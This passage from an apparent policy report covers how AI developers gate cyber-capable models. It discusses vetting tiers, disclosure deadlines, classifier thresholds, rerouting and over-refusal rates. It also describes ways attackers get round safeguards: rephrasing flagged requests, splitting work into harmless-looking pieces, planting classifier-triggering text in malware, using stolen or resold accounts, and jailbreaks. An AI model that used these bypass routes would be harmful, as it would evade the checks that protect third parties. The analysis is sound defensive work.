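Maintainers in Patch the Planet praise the quality of the reports. One project had already undergone a security audit and received many AI-generated reports, but the programme still found nine new vulnerabilities there in four days. Even these comments, which Trail of Bits chose for its own website, describe a backlog. One maintainer who called the findings accurate added, "It will take us a while to get through them all." Other maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to write patches.

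Human checking accounts for much of the reports' quality. OpenAI acknowledged in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that its models produce many false positives, and Trail of Bits' engineers checked every security issue before sending it to maintainers. Maintainers can't count on strangers to do the same. One maintainer complained that other AI-generated reports usually describe a real bug but misjudge whether it matters for security.

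Large companies can move much faster. OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 and says three were found and fixed within days of entering the code. Epoch AI, a research group, recorded a spike in severe vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations, including Google and Microsoft. Companies usually publish a flaw once they have a fix, so the spike probably reflects more repairs as well as more discoveries. Customers also have more patches to install. Neither Anthropic nor Trail of Bits counts installations, so the share of users protected must be lower than the share of flaws patched.

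Maintainers usually have 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw. Starting with reports sent in January 2027, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts that usual limit to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

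A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaw soon, and it may get a slow company to release a fix sooner. But if the two volunteers in the example still needed 150 days, publication on day 40 would leave their users exposed for 180 days instead of 120. Anthropic says it will agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports, which may matter more to volunteers than the deadline.

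### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026). In August, the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, to find a critical flaw in PHP while working for Patch the Planet. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of 21 October, another firm, Wiz, independently found this flaw and a second one.

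According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), PHP's maintainers had to change about 200 files and write more than 10,000 lines of code to fix the flaws. Everyone involved tried to keep the flaws secret for about ten weeks so that the patch and the news would come out together. On 20 October, the day before the release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to appear on forums. Calif then accidentally published a video of its working exploit. The next morning Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software, released versions that contained the fix.

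Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leaks and four days before the patch, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Someone may have told them about the flaws earlier, or they may have found the flaws themselves. Mass attacks began shortly after the release. Within about a week, attackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and breaching a network linked to the US government, according to Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*.

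The defenders' head start had therefore run out before anyone could install the patch. They were probably still better off than if they had started later. Two firms found the flaws separately, so attackers could plausibly have found them too, before anyone had started on a patch. The ten weeks also gave companies such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, time to prepare protections that can cover sites that have not yet updated. Krazit adds that many site owners took their sites offline while they waited for the patch.

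### How soon attackers catch up

How soon attackers get a comparable model depends on the attacker. A thief with an approved customer's account has access immediately. An intelligence service may have models that nobody outside it has tested. For most criminals, the timing depends on when comparable open-weight models are released and how well companies protect their general-purpose models.

Open-weight models matter because anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals, and no company can close the user's account. The best ones trail the leading closed models by some months in general ability, but the lag in building exploits could be longer or shorter. To measure that lag, testers would have to give both kinds of model the same targets, tools and budget, keep refusals from affecting the results, and record how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's earlier score.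 ExploitGym or AISI's simulated company networks would suit this better than CyberGym, which no longer distinguishes between the leading models.

How long website owners have to protect themselves depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind new models. The PHP flaws took about ten weeks to patch. If a team found similar flaws on its first day with a new model, and open-weight models were three months behind, website owners would have about three weeks to update before criminals had a comparable model. With a nine-month lag, they would have more than six months.

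General models from the same company catch up with specialised ones quickly. Sol came out the month after the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber and did better in OpenAI's test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Astra came out 24 days after GPT-5.6-Cyber and went on to beat it on ExploitGym. Restricting a specialised model therefore keeps its extra skill from the public for only a few weeks. It can keep the model's permissive behaviour from the public for much longer, but only as long as the general model's refusals and filters work.

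Attackers may also need much less than a comparable model, because they need only one serious flaw that defenders haven't found and fixed. Different teams can often find the same flaws. For example, according to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw.

Two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5. OpenAI says that the patch led five of the six teams planning to attack Firefox to withdraw. Several of them had probably built their attacks on the same flaw. Without the patch, some might have broken into the browser at the contest, and a criminal group with the same flaw would have had no reason to announce it.

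A long head start in finding zero-days hardly helps defenders against the many ordinary attacks that exploit old weaknesses, such as flaws a company could have fixed by installing last year's patches.

### The argument over wide and narrow release

Supporters of wide release worry about the defenders a short list leaves out. Glasswing had grown by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, by the Cloud Security Alliance's count, so many countries probably have no member. The list also favours widely used software. Nobody at a large technology company is likely to review an invoicing program for dental clinics, so if its supplier cannot use a good model, a flaw in it may remain until an attacker finds it. Companies on the list also gain a commercial advantage over competitors that are not.

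Independent researchers also have a claim to early access, since neither AISLE nor Calif is a major software maker. OpenAI similarly argues that its own programme's broad access for defenders is worth the added risk of misuse and of misbehaviour by the models. OpenAI sells that access, but this doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

Those who prefer tight restriction reply that a small clinic or hospital mostly installs software that other people wrote, so it benefits when a supplier fixes a flaw, whether or not it has a model itself. Proponents of differential access suggest that the developer or a government keep the most dangerous models and test other organisations' systems as a service. They propose this for keystone defenders, but a similar service could give the invoicing supplier a list of its flaws without giving it the model. However, the supplier would have to let an outsider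 see its code, and the companies that most need the help might not be able to afford it.

The best argument for restriction is that a developer can widen access later but cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Even with a hosted model, an attacker can do lasting damage before the developer closes their account. More than 4,000 of Anthropic's reports are still unpatched. If more people searched for flaws, the same maintainers would receive more reports, and some of the new searchers would keep their findings to themselves. The danger could then grow faster than the number of repairs.

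Supporters of wide release can answer that those flaws are dangerous no matter who has access to the model, because attackers may find them independently. Wider access would also let more people write patches, the stage where Patch the Planet has its largest backlog. And limiting access to a small group does not guarantee secrecy. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and the PHP secret leaked even though the people who knew it had strong reasons to keep it.

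The two sides agree more about particular tasks. Help with reviewing one's own code and writing patches is very useful to defenders and adds little for an attacker who already has good tools, so there is a strong case for offering it widely. Calif needed only a general model to find its PHP flaw. There is a better case for restricting help with building working exploits, although defenders also need some of this help to decide which of several hundred flaws to fix first.

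Early access to the most powerful models seems most useful to companies such as Google and Mozilla, which can find a flaw, fix it and send the update to users themselves. A 90-day head start could be enough for them. A volunteer project would probably need months of help from engineers who can check reports and write patches. If it got only the model, it would find flaws much faster than it could fix them.

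## How providers decide who gets access

Providers that want to give defenders a head start must decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all select customers before loosening a model's restrictions, but they ask for different proof and offer different things in return. Their checks establish an applicant's identity fairly well but show very little about how that person will use the model.

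### Applying for Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals and a small group of partner organisations. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers for people willing to prove they work in security. Daybreak now has separate applications for individuals, businesses and governments.

An independent researcher who wants Daybreak Blue needs an eligible paid plan and a setting called Advanced Account Security before starting the identity check. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, the process consists of a government ID, a know-your-customer check like those banks make, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. The identity-verification company Persona runs it.

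The researcher also needs a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. The key uses a secret that never leaves the device to answer a challenge from the website. OpenAI does not accept a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager as a substitute, and it checks the model of each key during registration. According to OpenAI, Advanced Account Security also turns off passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and account recovery by email. A criminal who has taken over the researcher's inbox therefore can't use it to get into the account. However, a researcher who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

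Any employee can start a business's application to OpenAI, but an administrator has to submit it. OpenAI may ask about the company's security expertise, the work it plans to do and the workspace it will use. It also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which favours a maker of widely used software over a small consultancy. A large contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval.

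OpenAI may check a business as a whole instead of asking each employee for identification. To sign in, an individual has to register a device that OpenAI can test. In May, OpenAI let organisations attest instead that their single sign-on, one company login for many services, resists phishing. Companies have security staff who can run such a login properly, but a company account also gives access to many more people.

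OpenAI requires all customers to agree to its ban on cyber abuse. Its listed access controls include legal attestations, which are signed statements about how the customer will use the model.

Customers need a second approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI verifies their security setup before turning the model on. Riley reports that, by default, API requests must come from networks OpenAI has approved. In November, OpenAI planned to extend the model to all Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks and to create a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

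### What Blue and Red unlock

Each tier changes how some models respond and leaves others as they were:

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
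| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

The exception for GPT-6 Astra applies only to people with Blue access whose organisation also has Red approval. They get fewer refusals, while an equally skilled person with Blue access who works alone gets the standard safeguards. Blue access makes no difference for anyone using GPT-6.2 Astra, so the tier that individuals can apply for does less on OpenAI's newest models than on its older ones.

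OpenAI's help page now limits Red to businesses, so individuals can't apply for it, though some have access as an exception. The August announcement had described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations.

In the API, an organisation owner enables the tier for one named project, and the programmer names both the tier and the model in each request rather than using a switch as in Codex. This lets a company keep its security work apart from a product that serves customers, but it also makes the project's API key valuable. OpenAI's reference page for Daybreak Red lists limits from 500 to 15,000 requests a minute, depending on the customer's usage tier, so a thief could make many requests before anyone noticed. The same page shows that customers cannot fine-tune the model, so they cannot train away its remaining refusals.

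Approved users still face some restrictions. In May, OpenAI's safeguards blocked vetted users from using its models to steal credentials, deploy malware, hide inside a network or attack other people's systems. These limits have since been loosened for Red customers, at least in some cases. For example, GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote a program that decrypts Chrome's cookies, which a thief could use to steal logins.

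### What each check proves

| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document and device signals | A real person with this name is probably applying | Their plans, and whether they will lend out the account |
| Review of an organisation | The company exists and does security work | Which employee is asking, and for which client |
| Legal attestation | The customer knows the rules and has promised to follow them | Whether the customer will keep the promise |
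| Security key or company login | Someone with an approved way of signing in opened the session | Who uses the session afterwards |
| Approved network | The request came through the customer's network | Which person or program sent it |

An identity check makes it harder to open many accounts under invented names, and it gives the provider a name to pass to the police. It probably deters casual criminals more than spies. North Korean operatives have for years used stolen or borrowed identities to get remote jobs at Western companies, and an operative hired by an approved company might never have to show OpenAI an identity document.

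Suppose a security firm with access to Daybreak Red has a contract to test the dental clinics' website, and one of its testers works on that job on Monday. On Tuesday, the tester asks the same model to attack a hospital that has not given permission. OpenAI's terms forbid the second job, but none of the checks in the table would detect it, because the person, key, network and approved organisation are the same on both days.

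An employer can notice misuse more easily than OpenAI can because it knows which contracts it has signed and which testers work on them. OpenAI therefore advises workspace owners to leave Daybreak off by default and enable it only for the staff who need it. A firm that gives access to 12 testers instead of all 200 employees has fewer insiders who could misuse it and fewer accounts to protect. But OpenAI has less control over this check than over any other, and the check fails if the firm's owner is dishonest.

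A security key is very effective against a fake login page because it works only on the real website. It does not necessarily stop device-code phishing, because the account owner enters the attacker's code on the real website and may touch the key during what looks like a normal login. Advanced Account Security shortens sessions, which limits how long an attacker can use a stolen one.

The approved-network rule closes part of the remaining gap. A criminal who copies an API key to a server abroad cannot use it for GPT-6 Cyber unless the requests go through the customer's network, but an attacker who controls an employee's computer can send them that way. The attackers in the Binance theft worked from an engineer's machine, so this rule alone would probably not stop a similar group.

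### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic initially gave access to a much shorter list of organisations through Project Glasswing. According to ITPro, the project started with a group of large technology companies as partners, plus around 40 other organisations responsible for critical software. Independent researchers could instead use the Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's less restricted models.

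On 6 October Anthropic merged the two. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and offers qualifying professionals three levels of access:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as monitoring for attacks and analysing vulnerabilities |
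| Red Team Access | Organisations that use the API or Claude Enterprise | Penetration tests and simulated attacks, but not work that could cause damage on a large scale |
| Specialized Access | The same kinds of organisation, with few accepted | Tests of the protections around power grids, aviation, telecoms, bank transfers and government networks |

The descriptions of the permitted work come from 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*, a report by the Korean news site iNews24. 정 also reports that Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access without a new application, while Anthropic and the US government jointly vet newcomers to that tier. A power company in a country that has poor relations with the United States may therefore struggle to get access, even if its security team is very good.

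According to Anthropic, people who hunt for bug bounties, maintain open-source software or do security research on their own may seek Defense Access. Customers in all three tiers can use Claude Mythos, under safeguards that differ from one tier to the next, whereas OpenAI varies both the safeguards and the models. An approved individual can therefore use a restricted Anthropic model for defensive work, but cannot use any of OpenAI's specialised models through the normal application.

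Anthropic grants approval to individual accounts, so a team with several organisation accounts must apply for each. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September email from the company to an applicant, says that dual-use work such as basic penetration testing will "no longer be blocked by default" for one organisation account. Separate applications are tedious for a large company, but they keep permissive access from spreading to unreviewed accounts.

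Vetted customers give up some privacy in exchange for fewer filters. An earlier version of Anthropic's programme rules required customers to let the company retain their data, and those who normally used Anthropic without data retention had to set up a separate workspace. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the October expansion as the same exchange, in which specialists accept closer monitoring. Penetration testers may find that hard to accept because their conversations contain clients' unpatched flaws, which the clients may have forbidden them to share.

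Anthropic also offers help to defenders who don't want to run a permissive model themselves. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, a free, opt-in service that regularly searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities using the company's strongest models. A second programme provides engineers and models to organisations that protect the equipment behind power grids, water systems and transport. To offer a scanning service, a provider mainly needs to check that the applicant maintains the project, which is far easier than checking a stranger's intentions. The maintainers still have to find time to review the fixes.

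### Google's Fairwind Program and Microsoft's existing customers

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, says it gives governments and trusted partners limited access to Google's defensive tools. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists healthcare and telecoms providers among the program's priorities. Some partners also get Google's specialised cyber models, which they can use inside CodeMender, a tool that finds vulnerabilities and writes patches.

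A tool can limit access by letting customers only submit a codebase and receive flaws and patches. This gives them less opportunity to ask for an attack on somebody else's server than an open conversation would. They could still submit stolen code, and a proof that a flaw is real can be useful to a thief.

Google has been less open about whom it selects. It had published no selection criteria when it introduced an earlier model for CodeMender in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Selection matters more for Gemini 4 Argon because trusted defenders get it with no cyber guardrails. Developers, businesses and consumers will get the model later, according to Zorz's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon followed in late October, also restricted to trusted defenders.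 The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), an AI-assisted news article, notes that Google ran the public benchmarks with the guardrails off, so the scores may not apply to the version ordinary customers eventually receive.

Microsoft can start from what it knows about the customers of Azure, its cloud service. For several years it has let selected Azure customers, mainly large ones with their own contacts at Microsoft, apply for weaker content filters on the OpenAI models it hosts. Starting with existing customers saves time because Microsoft already knows who pays the bills and whom to call if something goes wrong. But a long account history shows only that a customer is a real company, not that it has anyone who can supervise an agent that writes exploits. On this evidence, a retailer that has rented servers for ten years would look better than a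 new security firm with excellent researchers.

OpenAI and Anthropic require customers to apply to them for access even if they already have a cloud account. Customers who use Daybreak through Amazon's cloud still need OpenAI's approval. Anthropic lets Azure customers link their account, but they must still apply to its own programme.

### Access through other companies' products

Many organisations will never apply to a model's developer for access because they buy their security from other companies. OpenAI prohibits ordinary Daybreak customers from reselling access or building it into products for outside users, but a separate partner programme lets selected security companies do so. When the programme launched in June, Neowin reported that the first partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, and that they could build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products. That is the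 general model with fewer restrictions, so the offer did not cover OpenAI's most permissive model at the time.

The partner then has to decide whom to serve. Suppose it sells a service that attacks a customer's website and reports the weaknesses. A customer who enters a competitor's address will get a report on the weaknesses of the competitor's site unless the partner checks who owns it. OpenAI has vetted the partner, but it may know nothing about this customer.

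Legitimate businesses can do work very close to what providers restrict. Escape, which sells automated penetration testing, says that developing offensive tools is its whole platform, and Anthropic has approved it for research. A provider that admits such companies relies on their judgement about every client, but excluding them would deprive those clients of better tests.

Anthropic verifies users of coding tools built on Claude more directly. The user follows a link from the tool, signs in to Anthropic's verification site and applies for Defense Access or Red Team Access, so Anthropic knows who the end user is. It does not offer Specialized Access, the most permissive level, this way, so organisations with that access deal with Anthropic directly.

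Unauthorised resale is harder to control. An approved customer could secretly forward strangers' requests through its own project. The requests would carry a valid key and come from an approved network, so to OpenAI they would look like the work of a busy security team. Attackers already use illegally resold access, which shows that there is a market for it.

### How good the vetting has to be

OpenAI's completion test makes it possible to estimate how well vetting has to work. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced attack requests and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% on an ordinary account. The specialised model is therefore about 63 times as likely to complete one:

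**0.95 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 63**

All else being equal, vetted users and ordinary users would get the same number of harmful requests completed if the vetted group had about one malicious user for every 63 in the ordinary group. For example, if 1,000 malicious people with ordinary accounts each made ten harmful requests, Sol would complete 150 of the 10,000. If 16 malicious people with access to Daybreak Red each made ten, it would complete 152 of the 160.

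The comparison is based on the number of malicious users, not their share of each group. If the 1,000 are among a million ordinary users and the 16 are among 5,000 vetted users, their shares are 0.1% and 0.32%. The vetted group could therefore have about three times the public's proportion of malicious users and still produce about the same number of completed harmful requests, because it is much smaller. Adding customers to Daybreak Red raises the risk even if OpenAI vets the new ones as carefully as the old.

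The programme still adds risk when it breaks even, because the 152 requests come on top of the 150 from ordinary accounts and roughly double the total. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the other 4,984 users achieve, which the calculation leaves out.

The factor of 63 also depends on assumptions that are unlikely to hold:

| Change to the assumptions | How many times fewer malicious users the vetted group must contain |
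|---|---|
| None | 63 |
| Sol really completes 3% of such requests | 32 |
| Vetted attackers make ten times as many requests each | 633 |
| The permissive model's exploits are twice as likely to work | 127 |
| The provider stops vetted attackers after a tenth as many requests | 6 |
| Attackers with ordinary accounts try each request 20 times | About 4 |

The last row assumes that each of 20 attempts has an independent 1.5% chance of success, which gives a 26% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. But attackers also change their wording and split the work into harmless-looking pieces, as the Chinese group did with Claude, so the true chance could be higher or lower than 26%.

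Attackers with vetted accounts could also persist for longer, because they get working exploits, while attackers who keep getting refusals may give up. This makes the row with 633 quite plausible for an undetected intruder. Closer monitoring makes it less plausible, although misuse by approved users is harder to spot.

The count should also include stolen accounts. The operation that Huntress uncovered took over the accounts of 326 people. If just one in 20 of them had Daybreak Red access, the thieves would have had about 16 permissive accounts, enough to reach the break-even point even if every customer were honest. OpenAI's strict sign-in rules may therefore matter as much as its background checks.

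The same calculation gives a much lower requirement for Daybreak Blue. Sol completed 2.0% of the requests with Blue access, so the Blue group needs only about a quarter fewer malicious users than the ordinary group. Blue may help attackers more with requests milder than those tested, but the result supports a lighter check for Blue than for Red.

### Cobalt Strike

The security industry has tried to restrict a dangerous tool to honest customers before. Cobalt Strike is a program that imitates an intruder who has already got into a company's network. A tester installs a component called Beacon on one of the client's computers, controls it from outside and sees how far an attacker could get before the defenders react. Raphael Mudge released the program in 2012, and the software company Fortra now sells it and screens buyers before granting them a licence.

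Criminals obtained copies anyway, removed the licence check and shared the cracked versions. Ransomware gangs used them for years. In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share security information, obtained a US court order against the servers behind cracked copies. Microsoft linked ransomware associated with those copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024 the British police led an international operation that identified 690 addresses running unauthorised copies and took down 593 of them. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of such copies in circulation had fallen by 80% in two years.

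Vetting buyers could not prevent misuse, even if the seller rejected 99% of dishonest applicants, because anyone could duplicate a single leaked copy without Fortra's involvement.

Criminals with access to an approved account cannot copy GPT-6 Cyber the way they can copy Cobalt Strike, because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. OpenAI can close an account, reduce its limits or change the model for everyone within hours. A criminal with stolen access therefore has to avoid losing it, whereas a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike works until its owner deletes it.

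This advantage has limits. Closing an account doesn't delete the exploits an attacker has already saved. If someone stole the model's parameters, they could run it without OpenAI, much as they could run a cracked program. Fortra had to worry mainly about copies of its own product, but OpenAI's access controls also become less useful when another developer releases a comparable open-weight model.

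### Researchers who are refused or left out

Complaints about access come from honest people whom the filters block and from people who cannot join a programme. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security website, describes Anthropic's process favourably. Claude blocked the writer's legitimate security work in the morning, and the writer applied to the Cyber Verification Program and was approved that afternoon. This speed serves honest researchers very well, but it also suggests that the check was short. A same-day review can confirm a name and a public record of security work, but it leaves Anthropic little time to investigate much else.

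An applicant whom OpenAI rejects can retry the identity check if the site allows it, but support staff cannot overturn the decision or explain which checks led to it. This secrecy makes it harder for criminals to learn how to pass, but an honest researcher rejected over something like a mismatched document may never find out what to correct. OpenAI does not say on its help pages how many people it rejects. Anthropic and Google appear to have published even less about appeals.

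OpenAI revokes individual access if the user turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key. To regain access, the user must fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply. In one case, OpenAI found a technical problem in its own verification process, withdrew Blue access from the affected individuals and apologised. They also had to reapply, under the current rules and with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI does not explain the problem. If it had let people in without a complete check, OpenAI was right to remove them, but honest users lost access through no fault of their own.

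Approved users still have some requests refused. OpenAI invites them to report blocked requests that were clearly defensive, with a short, redacted description of the task. It asks them not to include exploit targets or third parties' confidential data unless it specifically requests them. This protects clients, but it leaves out much of the evidence that the system's owner permitted the test.

OpenAI has changed its products in response to some complaints, as it did with GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also says it is working to make Astra refuse Daybreak Blue users less often, and suggests they use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna until then. A researcher investigating a difficult flaw must therefore choose between a stronger model that refuses more and a weaker one that refuses less. Anthropic says it is trying to make its filters block developers less often when they are only writing secure code.

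Another objection, which ITPro raised when Project Glasswing began, was that outsiders could not test Anthropic's claims about Mythos because access was limited to selected organisations. The British AI Security Institute has since tested the model, but it is a government body with its own access arrangements. Independent researchers can now apply for Defense Access, but that tier permits only defensive work, so it is poorly suited to testing how well a model can carry out attacks.

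## Screening requests and monitoring accounts

Most people who use Codex or Claude Code never apply for trusted access. When they ask for help with security, the provider has to decide within seconds whether to answer, usually with little information beyond the text. Providers automate this decision with classifiers, which score how likely an exchange is to be harmful. If the score exceeds the provider's threshold, the system can block the answer, send the request to a weaker model or flag the account for review.

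### How a filter stops a request

OpenAI screens exchanges with its GPT-5.6 models in two stages. A fast classifier first checks only whether an exchange concerns a sensitive subject such as cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, trained to reason about safety rules, assigns the answer to a threat category and blocks it if the risk is high. The first stage saves computing power because most coding has nothing to do with attacks. But if it misses a harmful exchange, the second stage doesn't check it.

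Another classifier in GPT-5.6 Sol monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. If the classifier predicts harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to stop it for good. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models.

In May, OpenAI tried a request for a React exploit at different access levels. A vetted account got the exploit, but on an ordinary account the filter could flag the chat. The filter's notice advised users who thought the flag was wrong to rephrase the request or apply for trusted access. Rephrasing helps honest developers who have described a routine task clumsily, but it also helps dishonest ones get past the filter.

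### Rerouting on Claude Fable

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request:

| Category | Examples | Intended result on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
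| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, exploit development, finding flaws that other available models would miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying malware | Allow |

The missing check on the dental clinics' invoice page would probably count as low-risk, because many models could spot it. A subtle flaw in the same code could count as high-risk. The classifier therefore has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, and the right estimate changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

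When the classifier flags a cyber request, Anthropic can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This also happens in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The user sees a notice, Opus answers, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the classifier again if the flagged request is still in the conversation. If the user has turned rerouting off, the conversation pauses instead.

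Rerouting often gives an honest developer a weaker answer instead of none. It gives a criminal only what Opus 4.8 would have provided anyway, and Opus has its own filters. OpenAI instead lets users choose whether to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT or Codex.

The classifiers check everything that Fable reads, including files and search results. If a developer asks for a small change to the invoice page, the session might move to Opus because the agent opened a folder of old security tests. Criminals could fill their malware with text that triggers the classifiers, so that a defender's agent stops partway through analysing it.

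### Why most flagged users are honest

Suppose a provider receives one million security requests a month, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 80% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. With these invented numbers, the filter flags:

**Malicious requests: 1,000 × 0.80 = 800**

**Legitimate requests: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990**

Only 7.4% of the 10,790 flagged requests are malicious. The filter wrongly flags 1% of honest requests, but honest requests outnumber malicious ones by 999 to one, so false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than 12 to one. A provider that banned every account after one flag would ban mostly honest people.

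Lowering the threshold catches more attackers and blocks more defenders. The next table, also with invented numbers, uses the same million requests:

| Threshold | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests flagged | Extra legitimate requests flagged for each extra malicious one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 999 | – |
| Medium | 200 | 9,990 | 45 |
| Low | 50 | 49,950 | 266 |
| Very low | 10 | 199,800 | 3,746 |

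Each step flags more legitimate requests than the one before because the remaining malicious requests look most like ordinary work. Whether the last step is worthwhile depends on what those 40 extra malicious requests would have let someone do. A provider might accept the additional false alarms to prevent sabotage of a power grid, but probably not to prevent scans of a public website.

Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold for blocking requests to Fable 5, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the false alarms to frustrate users but accepted them so that people could use the model for everything else.

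The margin grew again after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, working closely with the US government, which had restricted access to Fable 5 because of the researchers' report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, then, attackers could already get almost everything it blocks from other models.

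A draft scale from Anthropic would rate a bypass of a model's safeguards largely by how much it adds to the tools attackers already have. One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Tricking a model into finding it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

A provider can also reduce errors by treating accounts differently. Suppose it can identify a group of accounts whose security requests are malicious one time in 100 instead of one in 1,000. With the same filter at the medium threshold, about 45% of the flags in that group would be correct, compared with 7.4% overall. Stricter limits for such accounts therefore harm fewer honest people for each attacker they stop. Anthropic says it considers account trust signals to reduce false positives on its Opus models.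 For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI gives its monitors more context to examine, in addition to Astra's stricter refusals.

### Measured error rates

OpenAI tested its two-stage filter for GPT-5.6 on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases from real use. The filter caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity and 94.8% of high-risk biological activity, and it would probably do better on cruder requests. For cyber activity, checking only the prompts caught 74.9%, while checking only the model's answers caught 79.8%, almost as much as checking both. This suggests that the answer is often a better indicator of danger than the request.

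Those results don't include a rate of false alarms. The nearest published figures come from OpenAI's tests of how often its models complete defensive tasks with and without Daybreak Blue:

| Task | Sol, ordinary | Sol, Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for security testing | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

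With Blue access, both models completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. OpenAI still reserves some work for other tiers, and Astra with Blue access completed only 3.5% of the advanced attack requests from the August completion test.

The filter's effect is much clearer on these milder tasks than in that test. An ordinary user would fail to get a proof of concept from Sol about 95% of the time, compared with 10% for a vetted defender. OpenAI means to keep exploit building from people it has not vetted, so these are not strictly false refusals. But they show how much work the policy denies to honest defenders who have not applied or whom OpenAI has turned down.

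Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity on Fable but doesn't give a number. Its billing rules suggest that false positives are more common in cybersecurity than in some other categories. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable begins to answer, but only in the categories with the lowest false positive rates, which do not include cybersecurity. Comparable measurements from 2025 do not seem to be public, so it is hard to tell whether honest users are getting more refusals than they did a year ago.

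### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. OpenAI is less concerned about jailbreaks that work for only one request, because real help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If a filter catches 80% of harmful exchanges and its misses are independent, an attack that needs three such exchanges would get through 0.8% of the time, and one that needs ten would get through about once in ten million attempts.

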